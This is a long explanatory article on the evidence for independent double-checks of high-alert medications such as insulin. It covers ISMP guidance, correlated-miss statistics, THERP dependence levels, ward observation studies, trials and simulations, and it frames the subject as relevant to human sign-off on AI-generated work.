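# Independent double-checking of high-alert medications in hospitals: the evidence, and what it implies for human sign-off on AI-generated work

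## What an independent double check is and why it is expected to work

An independent double check is a safety procedure in which two people separately verify the same dose of a medicine, and neither tells the other what to expect before both have finished. On hospital wards the two are usually nurses, and in hospital pharmacies they are pharmacists or technicians. People who handle medicines make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, and a second person ought to catch most of them. Sign-off, in which a person approves AI-generated work before anyone uses it, is expected to work for much the same reason.

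Hospitals mostly reserve independent double checks for high-alert medications, which are especially likely to cause serious harm when given wrongly. Examples are insulin, the blood thinner heparin and concentrated potassium. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit organisation, keeps a list of these drugs and updates it as reports come in. Mistakes with them may or may not be more common than with other drugs, but they do more harm to patients, according to ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings*. ISMP (2024) added injections of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after surveying hospitals, examining error reports and obtaining an expert review.

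*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) divides medicine use into prescribing, dispensing, administration and documentation. For insulin, a doctor enters the order, the pharmacy supplies the vial, and a nurse draws up the dose, finds the patient, injects it and records it. Most errors probably happen at administration, and nobody after the nurse can stop an error made there. A medication administration error is a dose given differently from the prescriber's order or the medicine's instructions. To prevent these errors, nurses verify the "five rights": right patient, right drug, right dose, right route and right time.

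A nurse can satisfy all five rights of medication administration and still give a harmful dose if the order is wrong. So ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* says both checkers should look beyond the order and ask whether the drug fits the diagnosis, whether the dose fits the patient's weight and laboratory results, and, for an infusion, whether the pump settings are right and the line is connected to the correct port.

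### One dose of insulin, checked three ways

Suppose a patient's chart lists 5 units of rapid-acting insulin before breakfast and 3 units before lunch. At midday, the nurse reads the breakfast line by mistake and draws up 5 units.

In a single check, one person verifies the dose. The nurse compares the syringe with the chart once more before injecting. This may well reveal the slip, but the nurse has just read "5" and is inclined to read "5" again because of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see.

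In a primed double check, two people check the same dose, but one shares information that may influence the other. For example, a nurse shows a colleague the syringe and the vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?", which ISMP gives as an example of an ineffective request. The colleague correctly confirms that the syringe holds 5 units but doesn't check whether 5 units is the right dose. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* also counts as primed any check that the two people carry out together.

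ISMP's definition of an independent double check requires two people to check each targeted part of the work separately, without knowing each other's results. In this example, the nurse who drew up the dose is the first checker and a colleague is the second. The colleague receives the syringe, the vial and the chart, but is not told the dose. The colleague opens the order, finds 3 units on the lunch line, reads 5 on the syringe, and only then compares results with the nurse.

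Both kinds of double check leave two signatures in the record, so a reader cannot tell from the record which kind took place. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, point out that researchers often count a documented second check as a completed one, whatever the two nurses did. This matters in practice because Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, puts truly independent checks at about 1% of administrations in one children's hospital.

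### Comparing, calculating and judging

"Check" covers several activities, and independence does not mean the same thing in each. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, define a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. A double check is the same comparison made twice. This definition does not depend on the number of people involved, so one nurse who compares a syringe with the order twice has double-checked. A barcode scanner that matches a drug to a prescription has made a single check.

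They distinguish checks from two related activities, calculation and plausibility review. A calculation generates new information, such as how many units a patient needs given a blood-sugar reading. In a plausibility review, the nurse uses professional knowledge without comparing anything, for example by noticing that the patient is about to skip lunch, so even the ordered 3 units might be too many.

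Independence is easy to define for a calculation. The second person works out the number without seeing the first result, writes it down, and then compares the two. It is harder to define for a comparison, because the checker must read one item before the other, and reading the first creates an expectation about the second. Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude that a comparison can never be fully independent. Good design can only weaken the bias, for instance by having the checker read the digits of an infusion rate from right to left. For plausibility reviews, they think independence hardly matters and a calm place without interruptions matters more. They would drop the term "primed check" and have researchers describe exactly what the checkers do. But the term still describes a real difference on a ward, which is whether the second nurse hears a number before opening the order.

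*Double-Checking* (David U, 2003) reprints a case from an ISMP bulletin in which two pharmacists independently calculated the correct dose, but a tenfold overdose got past them because the comparison failed. The first pharmacist worked out the right volume of interferon for an infant, 0.068 mL, but typed 0.68 mL into the computer. The second recalculated the dose and also got 0.068, but then misread the first pharmacist's entry of 0.68 as 0.068.

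### A principle from engineering

Early accounts of medication double-checking come from the United States in the 1960s. According to Westbrook, hospitals borrowed the engineering principle of redundancy to reduce administration errors. Nobody tested in clinical settings at the time whether double-checking reduced errors, but the practice still spread, and by 2012 it was standard in many British children's hospitals. Alsulami and colleagues write that medicine also followed the model of aviation, where double checks and checklists had become mandatory.

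Redundancy means installing a spare. If a cooling pump fails on one occasion in twenty and the spare is equally reliable, both fail on one occasion in four hundred, provided that their failures are independent. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021), who reviewed double-checking at a children's hospital in Michigan, object in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* that this theory concerns purely technical systems and doesn't justify applying it to people. A pump runs the same whether or not there is another beside it, but people may work differently when they know someone else is checking.

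The objection is fair to the hospitals but a little unfair to the engineers. By 1980, researchers studying human error in nuclear plants had a model of one person checking another, and it did not treat the two people like pumps that fail independently. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) described as "most unusual" the case in which the chance that both people fail is simply the square of the chance that one does.

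ISMP does not currently recommend double checks for all high-alert medications, and it ranks "checklists and double check systems" fourth among seven kinds of error-reduction strategy, as Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) report in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. But ISMP expects a large benefit when staff do the check properly, and it bases that expectation on a multiplication.

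### The multiplication argument

The bulletin that David U reprints calculates the effect of a double check in a pharmacy. People find about 95% of the mistakes in other people's work. If a pharmacy makes an error in 5% of the medicines it dispenses, and someone checks each one before it leaves, the check misses 5% of those errors, so 0.25% of the medicines reach the patient with an error. ISMP later applied the same calculation to an error rate of 1 in 10, which a check that finds 95% of errors would reduce to 1 in 200.

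This version has only one checker, and the multiplication is sound if the 5% miss rate holds for the errors that staff really make. That is a big assumption, because part of the support for the 95% detection rate comes from errors that researchers planted to measure detection, and real errors may be harder to spot. The 95% is also near the top of the range in the studies that ISMP tabulates, where detection runs from 15% to 100% depending on the kind of error and the checklist used.

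Calculating how many errors get past two successive checkers requires a further assumption about how their misses are related. Under statistical independence, one checker's miss makes the other's no more and no less likely. The miss probability is the chance that a checker fails to notice an error that is present. If it is 5% for each checker and their misses are independent, the first lets through 500 of 10,000 wrong doses and the second misses 25 of those 500, so 0.25% of the wrong doses get past both.

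Now suppose that the second checker misses half of the errors the first has missed. Then 250 wrong doses get past both, or 2.5%, ten times as many as before. The conditional miss probability, the chance that the second checker misses an error the first has missed, has risen from 5% to 50%. The second check takes the same nursing time but cuts undetected errors only by half, rather than to a twentieth.

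Testing each checker separately would not reveal the problem. The second checker could miss 250 of the 500 errors that the first missed and 250 of the 9,500 that the first caught, which is still 500 in 10,000, or 5%. To find how often the second checker misses an error that the first missed, one has to record which errors each person missed and count how many both missed.

### Why separate checkers miss the same errors

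ISMP recommends that the two checkers work separately so that they are less likely to miss the same errors. A hospital can require procedural independence, which means that the checkers work apart and exchange no information, but it cannot mandate statistical independence, which means that one checker missing an error does not change the chance that the other misses it too.

David U, drawing on a communication from John Senders of the University of Toronto, attributes the gap to where errors come from. An endogenous error arises within one person's mind, as when a nurse slips in a sum. Another person will seldom make the same slip at the same place, so a separate check works well. An exogenous error arises from the task or its surroundings, such as two drugs in near-identical packaging or a screen that shows decimal points poorly. The second checker sees the same packaging or screen and is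 quite likely to make the same mistake, however strictly the two work apart. The infant's interferon case fits this description at least in part, since anybody can easily overlook a misplaced decimal point.

The point has an exact form. Let *m* be the probability that a checker misses a particular error. It is small for a glaring error and large for a subtle one. Two equally good checkers who have no contact both miss that error with probability *m* × *m*. To find how often both miss across all errors, one averages *m*² over them, and the average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance:

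P(both miss) = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

The variance measures how much errors differ in how hard they are to see. It is zero if all errors are equally hard to see and positive otherwise, so any difference makes the joint figure higher than the simple square.

Take a case where checkers never miss half of all errors and miss the other half 10% of the time. The average miss probability is 5%, and its square is 0.25%. But all the joint misses come from the harder half, where both people miss 10% × 10% = 1% of errors, and 1% of one half is 0.5% of the whole. The variance supplies the missing 0.25%. Sharper differences do more damage, even though the average in every row below is the same 5%:

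| How often a checker misses each error | Both miss | Conditional miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every error, 5% of the time | 0.25% | 5% |
| Half of errors 10% of the time, the rest never | 0.5% | 10% |
| One error in ten 50% of the time, the rest never | 2.5% | 50% |
| One error in twenty always, the rest never | 5% | 100% |

The third row reproduces the pessimistic figure of 2.5% even though the two checkers have never communicated. This happens because the errors the first checker misses are mostly hard to catch, so the second checker faces a much harder batch than the first did. In the last row, the second check catches no further errors.

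Conditions can vary as well as errors, and the algebra is the same for both. In an appendix to Swain and Guttmann's chapter on dependence, the statistician R. G. Easterling considers two tasks that share a condition, such as the same operator, day or plant, and averages the probability of joint failure over all possible conditions. If noise and fatigue make both nurses miss more errors on some nights than on others, an analyst who uses only their average miss rates for the year will underestimate how often both miss the same error.

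This assumes that both checkers find the same errors hard. If they don't, the covariance between their miss probabilities replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. If one checker misses 10% of the first half of errors and none of the second half, and the other does the reverse, together they catch every error. A second check can therefore add more if it is of a different kind from the first. ISMP's advice to match the check to the hazard partly applies this principle. ISMP regards bedside barcode scanning as more reliable than a second nurse for confirming drug, dose and patient, and suggests using the nurse to catch wrongly programmed pumps and mixed-up infusion lines.

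### A scale of dependence

Analysts rarely know the conditional miss probability. Swain and Guttmann, who worked at Sandia Laboratories and wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, offered a way to estimate it. The analyst judges how strongly the second person's failure depends on the first's, picks one of five levels, and applies a formula. *N* is the second checker's miss probability taken by itself. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, print the formulas as the handbook's final edition of 1983 has them (THERP is the name of the handbook's method). The last two columns apply them to checkers who each miss 5%:

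| Level of dependence | Conditional miss probability | With *N* = 5% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 9.75% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

Each formula moves the conditional miss probability part of the way from *N*, the checker's own miss rate, to certainty: one twentieth of the way at low dependence, one seventh at moderate and one half at high. For a very careful checker, the result depends almost entirely on that fraction. With *N* at 0.1%, low dependence still gives a conditional miss probability of about 5%, fifty times the figure under independence. Halving such a checker's own miss rate therefore barely lowers the conditional miss probability when the checks are dependent.

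According to the handbook, the analyst should assign a higher level of dependence the closer two actions are in space and time, and the more alike the two people are in status, training and responsibility. When in doubt, the analyst should choose the higher level, and distrust any very small joint probability where one person checks another. Under these guidelines, an analyst would hardly assign zero dependence to two nurses from the same ward who read the same label within minutes of each other.

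The handbook illustrates the levels with a man who fills in his own tax return. If he adds up a column and immediately re-adds it the same way, dependence is high. If he adds from the bottom upwards the second time, dependence is low, though he may still misread a 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day and starts afresh, his arithmetic is practically independent of the first attempt, so the delay helps with endogenous errors. It does not help with exogenous ones. If an instruction on the form is ambiguous, he will probably misread it the same way the next day, and dependence is again high or complete.

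The fractions themselves deserve little trust. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values and said that much of the handbook's quantification was their own judgement. They rejected other scales because the results looked wrong. A logarithmic scale, for example, made joint failures unbelievably rare. Yang and Park note that the fractions never had a documented technical basis, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. When they estimated the fraction from student operators on a reactor simulator, the eight pairs of actions in their worked example gave values from about 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's figure for moderate dependence. These estimates are weak evidence about nurses, because each rests on one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the paired actions were steps in one operator's procedure, with no second person checking. The NRC published a newer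 model in 2021 in which analysts trace how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action, but the old equations remain in general use.

The scale also treats the first checker's miss probability as fixed, but social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share responsibility for it, may raise it. Suppose two nurses each rely on the other and go from missing 5% of errors to missing 10%. If their misses are statistically independent, 1% of errors get past both, which is four times the textbook figure but still much better than one nurse alone. If dependence is high, the second nurse misses 55% of the errors the first missed, so 5.5% get past both. That is slightly worse than the 5% missed by a single nurse who knew that nobody else would check.

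## Observation on hospital wards: how checks are done and whether errors fall

Two signatures do not show how two nurses checked a dose, so researchers have watched nurses on wards. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues placed observers on nine medical and surgical wards of a children's hospital in Sydney for 22 weeks in 2016. The observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Westbrook's figure of about 1% for truly independent checks comes from this study. PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…* summarises the study, which appeared online in August 2020, for the research centre where Westbrook works.

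### How the Sydney observers classified checks

The seven observers were qualified in nursing or pharmacy. They trained for eight weeks, until their records closely matched those of a colleague whom the team treated as the standard. Each then followed a randomly chosen nurse at some point between 7 am and 10 pm. The observer entered the drug, strength, dose, route and infusion rate on a handheld device, and noted how the nurses checked them.

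Hospital policy required an independent double check for most medicines and described it step by step, with a flow chart. Observers counted a check as independent only if the nurses separately completed every observable step, including comparing the medicine with the chart, reading the amount in the syringe and inspecting the final preparation. They counted the whole check as primed if one nurse gave the other a detail at any step, and as incomplete if the nurses left out a step.

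Policy required a check for 3,563 of the doses. Of these, 36 (1.0%) had an independent double check, 3,296 (92.5%) had a primed one, and 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none.

"Primed" is a broad category here. It includes pairs who worked independently except at one step, where somebody mentioned the drug's name, and pairs in which the second nurse just glanced at the syringe and signed. The researchers could not investigate whether the amount of priming made a difference. We can tell from their figures that almost nobody followed the whole procedure, but not how far short of it the nurses usually fell.

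### Step by step in a British hospital

Recording each step of a check separately gives a better idea of where independence breaks down. *Medication errors in children* (Alsulami, 2013) reports such a record from a 78-bed children's hospital in Derby, where policy required two nurses to check every medicine. Between April and July 2012, Alsulami, the only observer, accompanied nurses as they gave 2,000 doses to 876 children. The form listed 11 steps for every dose and four more for intravenous drugs.

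Nurses followed 11 of the 15 double-checking steps at least 90% of the time. Both nurses checked the measured dose 99% of the time, the drug 98% and the patient's identity 96%. Both were present when the child took the medicine in 83% of cases. They checked the speed of intravenous injections in 71% of cases and labelled the syringes used for flushing the line in 67%. They followed the dose calculation step only 30% of the time.

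Dose calculation was the only step that Alsulami defined as independent. The other steps only required both nurses to check, so a check that the Sydney observers would have called primed could count as full adherence in Derby. Read this way, the two studies agree quite well. Nurses nearly always do the parts of a double check that they can do together, but mostly skip the calculation, which they have to do separately. The 30% may be somewhat too low, because observers will not see a nurse do an easy sum mentally.

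Independent calculation was more common at weekends (48%) than on weekdays (25%). Alsulami suggests that doctors and other staff interrupt nurses less at weekends. The Sydney nurses also kept to required checks more often at weekends. But nearly a third of the weekend doses in Derby were intravenous, compared with about a ninth on weekdays. Intravenous doses probably need a calculation more often, which may explain part of the difference. Adherence to another step was lower at weekends, when both nurses were at the bedside for 68% of doses, compared with 87% on weekdays.

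Alsulami recorded 191 errors, or 9.6 per 100 doses. In 64 of them, a nurse had left the medicine for a parent to give unobserved, and the rest were errors of technique, preparation or timing. None was a wrong dose, even though most calculations had no visible independent check. This is weak evidence that independent calculation is unnecessary. Four in five doses were oral, and 62% were non-opioid painkillers such as paracetamol, which these nurses gave constantly. Since the policy covered every medicine, there was no single-checked group for comparison. The same person watched the check and decided whether the dose was an error, so that person's opinion of double-checking could have biased the count.

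### Error rates with and without a second nurse

The Sydney team separated those two jobs. Its observers had no access to the medication charts. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose later compared what the observers had seen them give with each child's chart. The team counted any departure from the prescriber's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, using 15 categories that excluded timing. The reviewer also rated how much harm each error could have done.

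This definition takes in many minor lapses, which helps to explain why the rates are so much higher than in Derby:

| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a double check of either kind | 3,332 (93.5%) | 416 (26.4%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for any error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |
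| Odds ratio for more severe potential harm (95% interval) | 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15) | 0.75 (0.57 to 0.99) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less likely with a double check. The researchers adjusted these ratios for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, and allowed for possible similarities between doses given by the same nurse.

Where the hospital required a check, double-checked doses had almost the same error rate as the rest. Westbrook and colleagues concluded that primed double-checking gave no additional safety benefit, which goes a little further than their data support. Only 231 doses lacked a full double check, and the researchers counted partial checks among them as no check. Because this comparison group is so small, the confidence interval runs from about a third lower odds of an error with double-checking to about a fifth higher, a range that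 includes a moderate benefit.

The 231 doses were hardly a random sample, either. In Dutch interviews that Zhao and colleagues review, nurses said they asked for a check when a calculation was difficult or a patient's condition was complicated, and were less inclined to ask when they knew the medicine well. If the Sydney nurses did the same, the unchecked doses were the easier ones, and equal error rates would hide a benefit. If they skipped checks because they were rushed, the unchecked doses would have had more errors anyway, and double-checking would have reduced errors even less than the ratio of 0.89 suggests. The study adjusted for factors such as whether a nurse was multitasking, but not for how hard the nurse found a particular dose.

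The sample is also too small to study rare, disastrous errors. An error that happens once in 1,000 doses has about a four in five chance of not occurring in 231 doses. Policy exempted only a limited group of medicines from checks, so the doses that required one included both high-alert and ordinary medications. A benefit limited to insulin or heparin could easily disappear in the average.

The study also does not test independent double checks. The observers saw 36 where policy required them and seven where it did not, and the researchers pooled these with the primed checks for analysis. If an independent check prevented a fifth of errors, the 36 doses would have had about 21 errors instead of 26, and a difference of five errors is too small to support a conclusion. The researchers measured primed checking, although the hospital's detailed policy called for independent checks.

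### Why chosen checks went with fewer errors

According to PCHSS, the medicines for which checking was optional included oral antibiotics, vitamins, creams, laxatives and nasal drops. Nurses still asked a colleague to check about a quarter of these doses, and the checked doses had about a fifth fewer errors. The odds ratio of 0.71 exaggerates the gap somewhat because errors were common. Dose errors accounted for the difference, with 17.3 per 100 doses when there was a double check and 29.0 when there wasn't.

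Westbrook and colleagues think that clinical judgement may play a part. A nurse who is unsure of a dose asks for a second opinion, and a colleague responding to a real question may look more carefully than one doing a routine check. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to choose a check, which fits this account. If it is right, the checked doses were riskier to begin with, and the true benefit of checking is larger than the measured one.

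The bias could just as easily run in the other direction and make checking look more effective than it is. Nurses chose to check more often when they were not multitasking and after six in the evening, when a ward may be calmer. The researchers could adjust for both factors, but they had no measure of conscientiousness. A careful nurse may ask for more checks and also make fewer errors, so checked doses could have fewer errors even if the second nurse caught none.

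The researchers also suggest habit as a possible explanation. A nurse who prepares several medicines together may ask the colleague who has come to check those on the mandatory list to check the others too. Whether an antibiotic syrup is double-checked then depends on what else the child is taking, so comparing checked with unchecked medicines partly means comparing different children and different drugs. Nurses also chose checks more often for medicines not given by mouth. Dose errors may well be rarer with an inhaler that delivers a fixed puff than with a syrup that a nurse measures in millilitres. Adjusting for route accounts for some of this, but not for differences between drugs given by the same route.

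Independence cannot explain this result, since only seven of the 416 chosen checks were independent. If chosen checks do prevent errors, then primed checks sometimes prevent errors, which the results for required checks would not lead one to expect.

The two odds ratios may also not differ from each other, even though only one is statistically significant. Dividing 0.71 by 0.89 gives 0.80, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 1.21 if the two groups of doses are treated as separate samples. A single odds ratio of about 0.8 would fit both groups. This study therefore gives only weak support to the plausible idea that a check works when a nurse asks for it and fails when the hospital imposes it.

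### Stronger associations elsewhere

Härkänen and colleagues (2015) found a much larger difference in a Finnish university hospital. Two nurse observers recorded how 32 nurses on four adult wards gave 1,058 doses to 122 patients, and the researchers compared the observers' forms with the patients' records to find errors. Nurses double-checked 856 of the doses (81%). The odds of an error were less than half as high for double-checked doses as for the others (odds ratio 0.44, 95% interval 0.27 to 0.72).

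There are several reasons to discount this result, which at face value would make double-checking one of the more effective things a ward can do. The researchers did not define double-checking, so it is unclear how separately the nurses worked. They searched for any factor associated with errors using stepwise regression, which adds or drops factors according to how strongly each is related to the outcome in the sample. Factors selected this way tend to look stronger than they are. Only 202 doses were given without a double check, and the study included only 32 nurses, so a handful who both skipped checks and made more errors could have produced a good part of the association.

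*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units, found that 24 of 34 units where a second nurse checked only the preparation of high-alert drugs reported five or more errors a year, compared with 8 of 30 that double-checked every drug and 9 of 24 that had no second check. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting that many errors as units that checked every drug, but units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug. If second checks explained these differences, the units without any should have done worst. More likely, the units differed in how readily staff reported errors or in how ill their patients were.

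*Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, found that errors were less likely to have caused possible or probable harm if staff had double-checked the medicine than if one person had checked it. This result is subject to a different kind of selection, because the analysis includes only errors. It therefore cannot show how many doses were correct under either system, and it leaves out every mistake that a check stopped.

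### What nurses find when they check

Observers in Sydney, Derby and Finland counted errors in the doses that patients received. A complementary approach is to count what nurses find during the check. In *What do double-check routines actually detect?*, Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) observed 690 double checks of chemotherapy drugs by nurses in three Swiss hospitals. They counted an inconsistency whenever something made a nurse depart from the usual routine, for example to ask a question or make a remark about the information on the label. Nurses found 28 inconsistencies, in 22 of the checks (3.2%).

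Half of the problems were mismatches between the label and the order. In one case, the pharmacy had prepared 400 mg of a drug when the doctor had ordered 390 mg. Nurses found the other half through plausibility reviews, which drew on what they already knew. For example, they noticed that an order gave the infusion rate for a first treatment when the patient was having the second. Comparing the label with the order would not have uncovered these problems.

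Three-quarters of the inconsistencies came from the doctor's order, and 18 of the 28 led somebody to correct the order. This affects how to interpret the Sydney result, because the reviewer there compared each dose mainly with the child's chart. A nurse who followed a mistaken order exactly would usually not have been counted as making an error, so the result would show little of the benefit of a second nurse spotting the mistake. However, Pfeiffer and colleagues did not judge how serious the inconsistencies were. Many concerned the length of an infusion, and a single attentive nurse might have noticed them too.

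In the Swiss data, nurses did 512 of the checks together, typically with one reading aloud to the other, and found 19 inconsistencies, or 3.7 per 100 checks. They did the other 178 separately, at different times or places, and found nine, or 5.1 per 100. Observers may have missed some of the discoveries in separate checks, because they had to infer them from a nurse's eye movements and later actions. The difference favours separate checking, but the numbers are far too small to settle which method is better, and only one unit, an outpatient infusion centre, used the separate method.

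Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors were present before the check and how many remained after it. The Swiss observers recorded what the checks found and the Sydney observers recorded the errors that remained, but neither team had both counts for the same doses. Both are easier to obtain in a simulation, such as the one in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, where nurses' double checks stopped none of 29 errors. None of these teams measured the conditional miss probability on real wards, which is the chance that a second checker misses an error the first has missed and is needed to calculate how many errors two checkers would miss together. The near-identical error rates in Sydney could mean that the second nurse missed almost everything the first had missed, or equally that the second nurse caught some errors but the first made more because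 they expected a colleague to check.

### How long a check takes

The Sydney observers timed 803 checks, from when the second nurse joined until the check was complete. The average was 6.4 minutes, with 7.9 minutes for intravenous medicines and 5.5 for others. That is about 107 hours of the second nurse's time alone for every 1,000 double-checked doses. Since a glance and a signature would take much less than six minutes, the second nurse presumably often stood by while the first prepared the medicine, so a primed check was not necessarily hurried.

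The figure leaves out the time spent looking for a colleague and any effect on the work the colleague leaves to do the check. *The impact of interruptions on medication errors in hospitals*, another observational study, reports that nurses were the main source of interruptions to other nurses' medication work, and that interruptions were associated with both procedural failures and clinical errors. It recommends medication systems that reduce the need for joint double-checking. If calling a colleague away causes errors, a check on one child's dose may make an error in another child's dose more likely. That error would not show up as an effect of the check in a comparison of checked and unchecked doses, like the one in Sydney.

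### Being watched

Nurses in Sydney and Derby knew that an observer was beside them, which may have led them to follow the rules more closely. The high rates of adherence in both hospitals are therefore probably somewhat inflated. Even while being watched, however, nurses checked independently for only 1% of the doses that required it, and this figure is unlikely to be higher when nobody is watching.

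The effect of observation on error rates is harder to judge. Alsulami cites two earlier studies in which observation had no significant effect, and does not consider it a major limitation. The Sydney team relied partly on the length of its observers' stay. They spent weeks on the wards before collecting data and then stayed for more than five months, and few people on a busy ward can keep up unusual behaviour for that long.

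Westbrook and colleagues expected any remaining effect of observation to exaggerate the benefit of double-checking, because watched nurses would comply more fully with the policy. But observation could also make the benefit look smaller. They compared doses that were double-checked with doses that were not, all under observation. If the nurses took extra care with every dose, a second check would have had fewer errors to catch than on an ordinary day.

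## Trials and simulations before 2026, and the reviews that weighed them

In a trial, researchers decide which doses get a second check, which removes the selection bias that makes observational studies on wards harder to interpret. Reviewers have found only two such trials in working hospitals from before 2026, and the main weakness of both is how the researchers counted errors.

### Two trials in working hospitals

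Kruse and colleagues published the older trial in 1992. It covered 129,234 doses of unrestricted oral, inhaled and topical medicines on three wards of a geriatric assessment and rehabilitation unit in New South Wales. According to Alsulami and colleagues, ward A used two nurses for 23 weeks and then one nurse for 23 weeks, ward B did the reverse, and ward C kept two nurses throughout as a control. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse (95% interval 2.45 to 3.51) and 2.12 with two (1.69 to 2.55), which is 29% lower.

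The researchers found errors by auditing medication charts, and for some kinds of error they relied entirely on voluntary incident reports. A chart audit will not reveal that a nurse signed for one tablet and gave another. In Derby, Alsulami watched nurses directly and saw 96 errors per 1,000 doses, about 40 times the rate in this trial. The two studies defined errors differently, but the trial probably missed most bedside errors, and part of the benefit may have been only tidier charts.

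The difference is also less certain than it looks. Judging by the width of the intervals, it rests on roughly 120 errors with one nurse and 90 with two. Koyama and colleagues point out in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) that the analysis treated doses as independent, although errors tend to cluster by nurse and ward. Accounting for this clustering would probably widen the interval for the difference, which would include zero if it were about a quarter wider.

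An adjustment of this kind made a large difference in the other hospital trial, the only one on a high-alert medication. Modic and colleagues (2016) assigned five units of an American hospital to either double-check insulin or follow the usual policy, which did not require double-checking. The trial covered 5,238 injections to 266 patients. Before the adjustment, double-checking was associated with clearly lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.64 to 0.81). Once the researchers allowed for nurses who gave many injections, the odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval more than three times as wide (0.59 to 1.21).

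Even the 0.85 is probably too favourable to double-checking. Nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records for errors in the other group. Self-reports usually miss many errors, so the double-checked injections could have looked safer even if the second nurse had prevented no errors.

The New South Wales trial also measured how much nursing time the second check took. *Double-checking medication administration* (Ramasamy, Baysari and colleagues, 2013) reports that single-checking would save 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, or about 20 hours for each error that double-checking avoided. More than 95% of the errors were minor. If the avoided errors were like the rest, avoiding one that was more than minor took at least 400 hours. Kruse and colleagues did not recommend double-checking, although reviewers often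 cite their trial as the best evidence for it.

### Planting errors and counting who finds them

Researchers can avoid the counting problem by planting errors in a mock patient's treatment and recording who notices them. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) did this with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses caring for a simulated adult with sepsis. One group had to give insulin, which hospital policy required nurses to double-check, and the other had to give midazolam, a sedative that needed only a single check. Both groups faced a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug.

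| Planted error | Found, single-check group | Found, double-check group | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for weight | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.90 to 27.74) |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0 to 408.5) |

The difference for the dose error is not statistically significant, and the 33% is only seven of 21 pairs. The difference for the vial error is barely significant. Its odds ratio and percentages are consistent with 11 of 11 pairs in one group and 7 of 13 in the other, so probably little more than half of the pairs had a chance to find that error.

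The bigger problem is that the two groups handled different drugs. Nurses know that insulin is dangerous and may check it more carefully whatever the policy says. The results give some reason to suspect this, because the double-checking pairs caught more errors than two independent checkers should. In the single-check group, 91% missed the dose error, so two independent checkers with that miss rate would both miss it 83% of the time, but only 67% of the double-checking pairs did. The same calculation predicts that 21% of pairs would miss the vial error, and none did. Chance could explain these differences in so small a sample. If it doesn't, something besides the second check was helping, and extra care with insulin is the obvious candidate.

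According to the PSQH reprint of an ISMP article, some inexperienced nurses in the simulation suspected an error, but a more experienced colleague talked them out of acting on it. Multiplying miss probabilities leaves out this kind of failure because it assumes that a pair catches an error whenever either person notices it.

Alsulami's simulation in a British children's hospital gave the result most favourable to double-checking. In it, 21 nurses prepared and gave medicines to mock patients, sometimes alone and sometimes with a colleague, in scenarios that contained prescribing errors and contraindicated drugs. Nurses working alone found 49 of 76 planted problems (64%), and pairs found 37 of 42 (88%). Nurses also made four preparation or administration errors of their own when alone and one when in pairs. The two methods took about the same time.

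These figures are almost exactly what would be expected if the two nurses missed problems independently. A nurse alone missed 36% of the problems, so independent pairs would miss about 13% (36% squared), and the actual pairs missed 12%. This is surprising, because when some problems are harder than others, pairs should miss more than the square. But the pairs missed only five of 42 problems, so their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 26%. The scenarios for pairs also differed from those for single nurses and may have been easier. Still, if the second nurse had added nothing, the pairs would have missed about 15 problems rather than five.

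### Some errors are much harder to find than others

A checker's success depends heavily on the kind of error. In a Toronto hospital simulation included in the review by Alsulami and colleagues, ten chemotherapy nurses did the second check on infusion pumps that an actor had programmed. Each nurse checked 14 pumps, half with the unit's existing checklist and half with a revised one.

| Planted error | Found with existing checklist | Found with revised checklist |
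|---|---|---|
| Pump programmed wrongly | 90% | 80% |
| Label does not match order | 45% | 60% |
| Wrong patient | 15% | 80% |
| Order clinically inappropriate | 0% | 0% |

Detection of wrong patients rose by 65 percentage points after the checklist added one specific instruction, to compare the name and record number on the patient's wristband with the label. The revised checklist also had a general reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense, but nobody found an inappropriate order with either version.

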